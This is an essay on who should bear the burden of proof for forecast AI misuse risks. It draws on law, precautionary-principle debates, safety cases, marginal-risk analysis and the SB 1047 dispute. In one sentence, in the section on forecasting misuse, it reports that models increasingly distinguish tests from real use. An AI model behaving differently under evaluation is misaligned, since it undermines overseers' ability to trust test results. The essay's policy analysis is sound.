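# Who bears the burden of proof for forecast risks of AI misuse

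## What a burden of proof is when the harm has not happened

A burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for a claim, or to persuade whoever is deciding. A party that fails to meet it loses the decision. Lawyers developed the idea mainly for disputes about the past, such as whether a debtor paid or whether the accused fired the gun. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), people apply it to harm that has not happened yet, usually from misuse, which is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. They disagree about who has to prove what before a company releases a powerful system or a government restricts one.

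In a typical case, a developer has trained a model stronger than its last, and biosecurity experts forecast that it could help an amateur attacker build a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), the largest public trial on the question, found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks. But the trial used older models, and someone has to decide now whether to release the new model, and with what safeguards.

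Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Rules made too early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing beforehand could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards biological weapons. If a company treats an inconclusive test as a reason to add safeguards and a critic treats it as a reason not to, they disagree about the burden of proof, even if they agree on every fact about the model.

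### Four things that share a name

When people say the other side bears the burden of proof, they may mean that it has to produce evidence, convince someone, or meet a certain standard of evidence, or that it loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. These burdens can fall on different parties, so it helps to consider them separately.

The duty to produce evidence is the lightest burden. A customer who wants a refund for a broken kettle has to show a receipt or a bank statement before the shop has to respond. Once she has, the shop needs evidence of its own, such as a record of an earlier refund. This duty can pass between the two sides several times in one argument.

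The duty to persuade, unlike the duty to produce evidence, stays with the same party throughout a case. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko, a former coal miner, claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. The judge who heard the claim found both sides' evidence equally convincing and ruled for him under a Labor Department rule that decided ties in the claimant's favor. The Supreme Court rejected the rule because a federal statute places the duty to persuade on whoever asks for an order, and a party with that duty loses a tie. Ondecko had produced enough evidence to match the other side's, but he needed evidence that was more convincing.

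The standard of proof is the size of the margin one needs. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how sure a jury must be before Texas could confine a man indefinitely in a mental hospital. American courts mostly use three levels. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The middle level is "clear and convincing" evidence, which some courts require in fraud cases, and the justices chose it for commitment. Chief Justice Warren Burger explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the parties.

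The default is what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In court, it follows from the duty to persuade, because the party with that duty then loses. Elsewhere, the default can favor the party with the duty. Suppose a landlord has to convince a rent board that an increase is fair, and the board takes two years to decide. The default is the rent the tenant pays in the meantime, old or new, and it may matter more to both of them than the final ruling. Similarly, a law might require an AI developer to persuade a regulator that a model is safe but allow sales to continue until the regulator rules, so the default would favor the developer even though it has the duty to persuade.

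### Two ways of being wrong

A false positive is acting against a risk that is not real, such as confining a harmless man, and a false negative is failing to act against a real one, such as sending home a dangerous man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that scientists ordinarily guard more against false positives, because a false claim accepted as knowledge distorts later work. A regulator who does the same risks treating a dangerous substance as safe.

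The relative cost of the errors gives one way to pick a standard. Let *p* be the probability that the risk is real, *F* the cost of a false positive and *N* the cost of a false negative. Doing nothing costs *pN* on average, and acting costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *N*).

If the two errors cost the same, the line falls at one half, which is the ordinary civil standard. If a missed risk costs nine times as much as a needless restriction, the line drops to one in ten. If a needless restriction costs nine times as much, it rises to nine in ten. (All this assumes that acting removes the risk entirely, that somebody can put numbers on the three quantities, and that average cost is the right thing to minimize. Each of those is open to dispute in the AI case.)

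Burger reasoned similarly, without the algebra. A mistaken commitment would injure the man more than a mistaken release would harm the state, so the two should not share the risk of error equally. But he did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric prediction is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard. The same problem can arise with AI, whether the claim is that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. If no available evidence could meet the standard, the default outcome applies in every case.

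### Courts look back, regulators look ahead

A criminal court decides whether a person did something in the past, and there may be witnesses. Regulators often have to judge what will happen, which no one can have witnessed.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted five to four to uphold an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order that refiners cut the lead in gasoline in steps over five years. Makers of lead additives had argued that the agency needed proof of actual harm. Such proof was hard to get because people also took in lead from food and old paint, and nobody can tell where lead in the blood came from. The statute covered additives that "will endanger" public health, and the court reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it ends up missing it. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger combines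 probability with severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can be enough. He added that in environmental medicine certainty may come only after the harm has occurred, so a regulator who waits for it will often be able only to react.

*Ethyl* rested on the wording of one law, so it doesn't establish that regulators may always act on a forecast. Four years later, in a case about benzene in workplaces, the U.S. Supreme Court reached nearly the opposite result under a different law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that the agency had to show that exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. He also noted that for some toxic substances Congress had put the burden on the other side. Legislators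 have assigned the burden differently for different hazards.

A regulator can also revise its decision, whereas an acquittal is final. Stevens pointed out that the agency could set an exposure limit, keep monitoring workers below it, and tighten the limit if its assumptions turned out wrong. A provisional decision can arguably rest on weaker evidence than a permanent one. With AI, the scope for revision depends on how the model is released. A company can add filters to a model that runs on its own servers, or withdraw it, but cannot recall a model once outsiders have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

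A regulator who waits for more evidence has still made a decision. A scientist can suspend judgment about a chemical, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that officials have to treat it one way or another in the meantime. While the EPA worked on its lead rule, vehicles kept emitting hundreds of thousands of tons of lead a year. Restriction also causes losses while it lasts. A biologist who cannot use an AI model this year loses this year's benefit, even if the regulator lifts the restriction next year.

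### What there is to prove about an AI system

"This model is dangerous" is too vague a claim for anyone to bear the burden of proving or disproving. A more exact question is often how much uplift the model gives, meaning how much better people do a harmful or harm-relevant task with AI than without it. In an invented example, if 5 in 100 novices finish a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and 8 in 100 finish it using the internet and a model, the uplift is three percentage points. A study has a null result if it finds no statistically significant effect. This means that any difference it measured was too small to distinguish from chance, but there may still be a real effect.

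Written tests are a poor substitute for measuring uplift directly. Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks leave out hands-on skill. The benchmarks also cannot show whether a novice could get an expert answer from the model and then use it in the lab.

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond that from tools people already have. Uplift is only part of it. In simplified form, the expected extra harm per year is

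(*n*₁*p*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀) × *H*,

where *n* is the number of people who attempt an attack, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *H* the harm from a success. The subscript 1 stands for the world with the system and 0 for the world without it. A model with large uplift adds little if hardly anyone tries. A model with no uplift at all could still add risk, if it emboldened more people to try. The answer also moves with what one puts into the world without the system: search engines only, or also the models that other companies gave away last year.

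Most of these quantities are hard to observe, so developers have mostly tied their safeguards to something they can test. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which specified safeguards become mandatory. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) quotes OpenAI describing its models as on the cusp of such a threshold, and notes that Anthropic had activated a stricter tier of safeguards. Below the threshold, a developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to pose a serious misuse risk. In the version described by *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, the developer shows that the model does badly on test tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and concludes that misuse risk is tolerably low. This argument is appealing because it needs no forecast of what attackers will do, but once the model does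 well on the tests, the developer has to consider attackers.

### Why misuse is harder to forecast than accidents

An engineer can measure how often a valve fails by running a thousand valves until they break. AI misuse is harder to measure because it depends on whether someone wants to cause harm, and people with such plans hide them. It also depends on what else they could use. An attacker with a degree in microbiology may gain little from a model, and an attacker refused by one model may try another. Attackers also look for gaps in safeguards, so a failure rate from last year's attempts may not hold for this year's.

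AI misuse depends on people's intentions, which limits what one can borrow from the law of toxic substances such as lead and benzene. *Addington* comes closer, because the jury there had to predict what a person would do. But that jury was judging a particular man with a history of threats and assaults, and it heard two psychiatrists' opinions of him. Forecasters of AI misuse have to predict the conduct of people nobody has identified.

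Some kinds of misuse are easier than others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong, with many incidents on record, whereas for catastrophic risks it finds limited real-world exposure and has to rely mainly on capability evaluations and expert assessments. Someone who forecasts fraud badly will find out fairly soon. A bad forecast about an engineered pandemic could stand for decades. (The contrast with accidents is one of degree, though. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test apart from real use, so a good result in testing is a less reliable guide to malfunctions too.)

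### Four positions

People disagree about who must prove what when a forecast is serious but a study has produced a null result. Under the precautionary position, a developer must show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, even if nobody has established that it would cause harm. Under the evidence-first position, those who want to restrict a model must show that it adds risk beyond the tools people already have. Under the cost-benefit position, decision-makers should act whenever the harm they can expect to avoid outweighs the downsides of acting, whichever side has failed to prove its case. Under the de minimis position, they may ignore a risk if its probability is small enough, however bad the outcome would be.

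## The precautionary position: developers must show that a model is safe

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious harm before scientists have established that it will happen. Some are so mild that almost everyone accepts them. Stricter ones would keep a product off the market until its maker had shown it to be safe, and people who want AI developers to bear the burden of proof usually rely on one of these.

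### Rio and Wingspread

The standard example of a weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Opponents of regulation can therefore no longer object merely that the science is unsettled. This lowers the standard of proof, but the burden stays on the government that wants to act, which must still produce evidence of a threat and make the case for its measure.

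The most quoted strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Under their statement, the proponent of an activity that threatens health or the environment, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. The proponent must both produce the evidence and make a persuasive case. In practice, the default also tends to shift against the activity, because the proponent has to wait while making the case. The statement doesn't specify how convincing the case must be or who judges it.

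Hong and colleagues' trial with novices produced a null result. Under the Rio Declaration, a developer could not treat the lack of proof of uplift as sufficient reason to postpone safeguards, but a government would still have to explain why it expected harm and why the safeguards were worth their cost. Under the Wingspread Statement, the trial would be one piece of evidence in the developer's case for safety, and the developer would have to explain why a result from older models applies to the new one.

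In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein objects to the strong version of the principle. He accepts the weak version as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty. He cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step on global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem.

### Why the firm should carry the burden

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends the strong version with industrial chemicals in mind. He argues that regulation should apply by default when an activity poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat, and that whoever wants to carry on the activity has to overcome that default. Sachs adds the word "serious," which the Wingspread statement lacks, so that trivial dangers don't trigger the rule.

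His main argument concerns who will do the research. Evidence about a product does not exist until someone pays for it, and the firm is well placed to pay, since it knows the product and profits from it. Whether it does so depends on what it can gain. Under the U.S. Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when Sachs wrote, the EPA had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. A manufacturer that tested its own chemical could end up helping the agency, or a future plaintiff, to build a case. Manufacturers had to submit health data on a new chemical only if they already had some, and 15 percent of their notices contained any. The EPA could order tests, but each order took between two and ten years. After thirty-five years, basic toxicity data existed for a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had come onto the American market, and the agency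 had restricted five. (Congress amended the act in 2016.)

Sachs calls this behavior "strategic ignorance," a term borrowed from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. The same incentive could easily arise in AI. If a government had to prove uplift before it could restrict a model, a developer would gain little from a careful uplift study. The developer could already sell the model, so a null result would change nothing, while a positive result would give the government the evidence it needed to restrict the model. If the developer had to prove safety instead, it would need the same study to bring the model to market.

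There is also a moral argument that a firm that profits from exposing strangers to a risk owes them a justification, and owes it beforehand if nobody could repair the harm afterwards. Sachs thinks lawsuits work tolerably well for surgery, chainsaws and skydiving, where the victims are few and often accepted the risk. They work badly when the harm is spread over a whole population that never agreed to it, or when the damages would exceed everything the firm owns. A pandemic engineered with a model's help would meet both conditions.

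The argument from information is weaker for misuse than for chemicals. A developer can find out what its model can do and watch how customers use the version on its servers. But it has no special knowledge of how many people want to build a biological weapon or how far they have got, and an intelligence agency probably knows more. Sachs's reasoning therefore supports making developers produce evidence about their models and safeguards, but gives much weaker support for making them produce evidence about attackers.

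### Drugs and chemicals

Sachs defends the strong version against critics who call it unworkable, arguing that American regulators have worked with it for decades. Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The manufacturer has to run clinical trials, hand over the data on risks and side effects, and persuade the agency that the drug is safe and effective. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works, and adequate tests of its safety under the conditions of use on its label. Anyone who knowingly sells an unapproved drug risks up to ten years in prison.

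Before 1962, drug manufacturers had to apply to the FDA, but an application counted as approved unless the agency objected. If the agency was slow or overworked, the drug went on sale. Congress then required the agency to approve a drug before it could be sold, so a delay now keeps the drug off the market.

Sachs notes that the United States built the world's most innovative and profitable drug industry under these rules. This is good evidence that an industry can survive when its firms bear the burden of proof, but it doesn't show how many useful drugs arrived late or never, which is what worries the critics.

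REACH, the European Union's 2006 regulation on chemicals, divides the burden more finely. According to Sachs, a firm that makes or imports ten tons or more of a chemical must submit basic toxicity data, under the slogan "No Data, No Market." In the thirty years before REACH, European regulators had required 70 risk assessments, out of more than 30,000 chemicals in substantial production. Under REACH, the firm's burden for most chemicals is largely to produce evidence. After a set date, nobody may sell substances of "very high concern," such as carcinogens, without authorization. To get it, a manufacturer can show, among other things, that the substance's social and economic benefits exceed its costs, and it must examine whether safer substitutes exist. The duty to persuade therefore falls on firms whose chemicals have already raised concern, and they can meet it without showing that the chemical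 is harmless.

### Versions written for AI

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar duty for AI developers. A regulator would list the catastrophes of concern and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, and a developer would have to show that its activities kept the probability of each catastrophe below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons that threaten global security and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. The idea comes partly from nuclear power, where the designer of an American reactor must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

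The developer could draw its evidence from the model's outputs, including those produced when testers attack it, from study of the model's internal workings, and from how it trained the model. Wasil and colleagues would also count the developer's practices, such as its information security and emergency plans.

The reactor limit is a rate per year. The AI limits don't specify a period, and it's unclear whether each applies to a model, a company or the whole industry. If 50 models each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. The AI limits are only illustrations, and a regulator could specify the period and what each limit applies to, but until someone does, a developer can't know what it has to prove.

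A safety case is a more general way to meet the burden of proof. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when people came to doubt that following design rules was enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. It also sketches an example for a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use.

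The objective in their sketch is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million. The argument is that the system is not capable enough to cause such an event, and the developer breaks this claim down into a list of dangerous abilities that the system lacks. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside testers, experts' views on what level of ability is dangerous, and a forecast of how much users could improve the system after release. The scope covers who has access, on what terms, and when the case expires. The developer allows a margin for one year of improvement in the tools and prompts that people build around the model, and for a limited amount of further training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

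By default, reviewers assume that a system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The scope of a safety case matters for misuse, because a case that relies on monitoring users does not apply to a copy of the model that someone runs on their own computer.

Some AI companies already have a policy of applying safeguards unless tests show that a model is below a capability threshold. A company making a safety case must do more than show that it followed this policy. It must justify the threshold by explaining why a model below it is safe enough.

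Critics of safety cases in other industries warn that these documents can create false confidence because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They wrote that developers did not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of systems much more dangerous than those of 2024. If that is still true when such a system is built, a strict reading of the default would keep it off the market, which supporters of the precautionary position would see as the rule working as intended.

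Some lawyers base the reversed burden on existing international law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, and that developers should have to understand the possible harms of their products before selling them. They cite precedents such as a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, under which states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that this would not endanger people or marine life.

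A general reversal of the burden of proof has little legal support. Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support, and they quote a 2010 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden. They also write about extinction, so anyone applying their argument to misuse has to show that the forecast harm is grave enough. A more modest reading has more support. Trade and European courts have let governments justify health restrictions while the science was uncertain, and in a dispute over asbestos, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. On that reading, international law could help a government that chose to put the burden on AI developers, but doesn't require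 it to do so.

### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks too. If a government must guard against every possible harm, it must also guard against the harms of its own precautions, so the principle rules out both acting and not acting.

Most of Sunstein's examples are precautions that create risks of their own. Long trials protect some patients from bad drugs but deprive others of good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. In 2001 the head of the EPA worried that the cost of removing arsenic from drinking water would force small water companies to close and lead their customers to dig wells with more arsenic. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle looks workable only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest. He says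 they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, trust nature too much, and focus on whichever danger comes easily to mind.

The argument also applies to AI. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some questions from vaccine researchers. A strict rule for one company's model may send users to another with weaker safeguards, much as the arsenic rule might have sent people to wells. John McGinnis, a legal scholar whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that AI's benefits are certain while there is no consensus on its existential risks, so regulation aimed at those risks should wait.

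Some defenders reply that precautions should be proportionate, so a government with weak evidence has options between a ban and doing nothing. Sunstein himself suggests that weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence a duty to control it. He also praises much of the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, under which officials should examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction. Treaty negotiators similarly banned the pesticide DDT worldwide but let countries register to keep using it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Proportionality answers the charge of paralysis by weighing one risk against another, so a critic can fairly question how much of the strong version remains.

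A second reply requires a minimum of evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher David Resnik's rule that people should take reasonable measures against serious and plausible threats. A plausible threat needs scientific arguments behind it, such as a precedent or a close analogy, but it may still be very unlikely. This rules out some imaginary harms on both sides, but it can't settle a case where both sides have plausible threats. Sunstein had also already included a low standard of plausibility in the version he criticized.

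Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, is more demanding. He would choose the option with the least bad worst case only if four conditions hold: nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, those outcomes are realistic, and the decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The last condition is the difficult one for AI. Someone who thinks a new model will mainly produce better office software may accept that it holds, but someone who expects the model to speed up cancer research will not, so Gardiner's argument gives them no reason to focus on the worst case.

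Sachs replies that Sunstein attacks a rule hardly anyone proposes. Sunstein's version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In Sachs's version, a firm can escape the regulation by showing that the risk is acceptable, and legislators decide what counts as acceptable. He compares this with medical licensing. Every American state forbids people to practice medicine without a license, although the rule limits the supply of doctors and some 65 million Americans live in areas short of health professionals. Legislators could see risks on both sides but still chose a default, and an applicant can meet the burden of proof by passing the exams.

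This seems right as far as it goes. Sunstein's argument defeats the strong version as a universal guide to action, but a legislature that puts the burden on one class of products is doing something narrower. It has to accept the costs of delay knowingly, and the paralysis objection can't tell it whether those costs are too high. (Sunstein later proposed separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms, which suggests that he did not think the subject closed either.)

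The exam carries over less well from medicine. Medical students can find out in advance what a competent doctor has to know, but nobody has yet written a comparable exam that tests whether a model would help a terrorist.

### Whether the principle is coherent

A more technical objection is that no precautionary rule is compatible with everything else a reasonable person would want from a decision rule. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson took the principle to mean that, if two acts could lead to equally terrible outcomes, one should prefer the act that is less likely to do so. He proved that no rule can satisfy this principle along with several other conditions for rational choice, including that some change in the chance of ordinary benefits can make up for a change in the chance of disaster.

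Thomas Boyer-Kassem answered in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) that Peterson's proof depends on premises a defender of the principle can reject. He argued that Peterson's way of representing uncertainty is not general enough, and that Peterson's formal statement of the principle does not capture what its supporters mean. He also objected to the condition about trading. People who think a catastrophe and an ordinary benefit can't be measured on one scale have no reason to accept that a rate of exchange between them exists.

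Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved further impossibility results for two plausible ways of stating the principle as a decision rule. They show how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. As a rough illustration, which is not his proof, suppose a hospital's AI system would save thousands of lives but raise the chance of a man-made pandemic by one in a trillion. A rule that never accepts a higher chance of catastrophe forbids the system, which seems absurd. If the rule allows an exception because the increase is so small, it must allow the same exception for each later system like it, and with enough systems the total becomes a risk that the rule was supposed to prevent.

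Stefánsson leaves open what to conclude from his results. Readers who think rationality requires his conditions can give up the precautionary principle, while those who want to keep it can give up a condition or use the results to identify where the principle should not apply.

These results don't count against simply requiring a developer to make the case for its model. They concern rules for choosing between options, and a burden of proof can be combined with almost any such rule. REACH, for example, accepts trade-offs, since it lets a manufacturer argue that benefits outweigh risks. The difficulty arises if the standard disqualifies a model for any increase in catastrophic risk, however small the increase and however large the benefit.

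### Whether anyone could prove that a model will not be misused

No developer could prove, in the strict sense, that a model is safe. Wasil and colleagues reported in 2024 that there were few examples of formal guarantees about the safety of leading models, but better mathematics would not remove the main obstacle, which is that a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. Whether an answer about growing bacteria counts as misuse depends on who asked for it and what they do next, and neither fact is inside the model. Drug approval avoids this problem because the manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe for patients who take it as directed, and clinical trials don't measure whether someone could use it as a poison.

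It is more reasonable to ask developers to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below some limit, but the limits people have suggested are far too low to confirm by experience. If catastrophes happen at a rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is *e*^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 percent when *rT* is about 3. To show with 95 percent confidence that *r* is below 1 in 10 million, from a clean record alone, a developer would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe. For a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, it would need about 300,000 years.

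So the developer has to calculate the risk from its parts, as reactor engineers do when they combine the failure rates of pumps and valves. Suppose that 20 people a year would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help (an invented figure). To keep the expected number of additional successes below 1 in 10 million a year, the model must add less than 5 in a billion to each person's chance of success. A trial with 153 novices cannot detect an effect anywhere near that small. The developer could try to show that the risk is this low by multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, but this works only if the safeguards fail independently. An attacker who learns to disguise a question may get it past both the model's own training and an outside filter.

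If a regulator insists on such a number, the developer will either fail or submit a figure that rests mostly on guesses. Sachs allows for other standards and gives the example of a firm that wants to store hazardous waste for a long time. Before it begins, the firm must show that it meets set requirements for construction, monitoring, labeling, financial security and emergency response, but it doesn't have to prove that nothing will ever leak.

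An equivalent for AI might require a developer to show that skilled testers, with a stated budget and time limit, failed to get usable help from the model with a list of weapons tasks. The developer might also have to show that its monitoring caught most of their attempts, and that it could close a gap within a day of learning about it. A company could pass or fail such a test, and an outside body could repeat it. The regulator could demand longer tests or better testers as models improved, and require very little from the developer of a model that was plainly too weak to help.

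Passing would then show only that the safeguards held against a certain amount of effort. A real attacker might make more, so passing would not settle the public's main question, which is whether the model is safe. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must show that the system is safe enough, and that a list of the tests the developer ran is not sufficient. The test results would be evidence, and someone would still have to judge whether the effort they represent is enough. Sachs would give that job to a government agency. He warns that the agency would need expert staff, and that without the money for them it could end up providing only the appearance of oversight, as he thinks happened with offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

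## The evidence-first position: those who want restrictions must show added risk

Under the evidence-first position, anyone who wants to restrict a model has to show that it adds risk. If the evidence is inconclusive, the restriction does not go ahead. Hong and colleagues' null result would therefore leave the developer free to release the model.

People who hold this position usually argue that a restriction takes something away from researchers, companies and ordinary users as soon as it applies, while the harm it guards against is a conjecture. A government that acts on conjectures will sometimes impose these losses without preventing any harm. It may never find out, because a harm that was never going to happen looks the same as one that the restriction prevented.

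### Stronger rules need stronger evidence

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known academic statement of the position. The seventeen researchers argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy," the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. They thought major laws written without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

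They did not define "highly committal." The phrase most naturally means a rule that is burdensome or hard to undo, such as a ban on publishing a model's weights. A duty to report test results would commit a government to much less. On this reading, the standard of proof rises with the severity of the rule, much as in the ladder Sunstein suggested.

The paper predicted that much more powerful and risky models would arrive soon, and recommended an early-warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. It also called on researchers and officials to draw up a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. People who disagree about how likely an AI-assisted attack is could still agree in advance on what a government should do if models reached a certain level of capability.

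Casado (2024) took a harder line in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, arguing that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He wrote that discussion of those risks was still largely hypothetical. He noted that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but said that far stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also said that nobody had found a meaningful example of deepfakes swaying the 2024 U.S. presidential election.

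False alarms like these are a good reason to ask forecasters for their evidence. They are weaker evidence about the next model's risks, because a forecast that was wrong about GPT-2 could be right about a system thousands of times more capable.

It is also hard to justify applying the principle only to governments. If decisions that are hard to undo need strong evidence, publishing a model's weights seems to need it too, since nobody can recall the copies. An evidence-first advocate can answer that people are ordinarily free to publish without justification, whereas a government needs one to stop them. That is a respectable view about liberty, but it makes the default depend on who is acting rather than on whether a mistake can be undone.

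### What it takes to show marginal risk

The most developed account of what critics would have to show came from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote about open models, meaning those whose weights are widely available. For each kind of misuse, they ask for an analysis in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
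2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what open models add, given those risks and defenses.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The answer to the fourth step, like any estimate of marginal risk, depends on what the model is compared with. An open model can be compared with the same model behind a company's filters. If users can easily get around the filters, the open version may add little risk beyond the closed one, even though both add a lot beyond a search engine.

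Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies and found the analysis incomplete in six. One of the six had reported that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the information was already on the internet, and that obtaining it might not be the main obstacle to an attack. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but the studies didn't establish on their own that open models increased the risk.

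They also assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged the risk to be considerable for sexual images made of people without their consent, because someone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, amateurs found the adapted model much easier to use than Photoshop, and there were already real victims.

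So the framework can support a finding that AI adds risk, and the people who devised it were willing to make one. But the images had already harmed people by the time anyone analyzed them. For a biological attack that nobody has carried out, the evidence for the fourth step has to come from proxy experiments or expert judgment.

A finding of low marginal risk can also go out of date. The 2024 finding on security flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically. By late May 2026, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 software flaws across 281 open-source projects after giving defenders early access to its Mythos Preview model, and the projects had patched 97. This doesn't contradict the 2024 finding, because Mythos is a closed model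 and defenders were using it. But it suggests that such a finding should specify the period it covers, as Kapoor and colleagues recognized when they wrote that the risk would change with models and defenses.

They also noted that the framework provides no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether a company should release a model, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

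Casado borrowed the term "marginal risk" but used it to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, as internet worms once did. Suppose a model doubled the number of successful attacks that use a well-known method. Kapoor and colleagues would count the extra attacks as marginal risk, but Casado's definition might exclude them. He cited academic experts in support of his view, but his test is harder to pass than theirs.

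### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature debated Senate Bill 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would not have needed a license, but they would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps against any such ability they found. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported the bill as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

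Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Lofgren supported rules against "demonstrable" risks, including discrimination, misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes, but she saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties. She also objected that the standardized tests a developer would need in order to comply did not exist yet.

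Lofgren cited Kapoor and colleagues as support for the claim that evidence was lacking. They had found that research was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, which means the risk could be low or high. That finding justifies a vote against the bill only if combined with a rule about which side should lose when evidence is missing, and Lofgren assumed it should be the bill's supporters.

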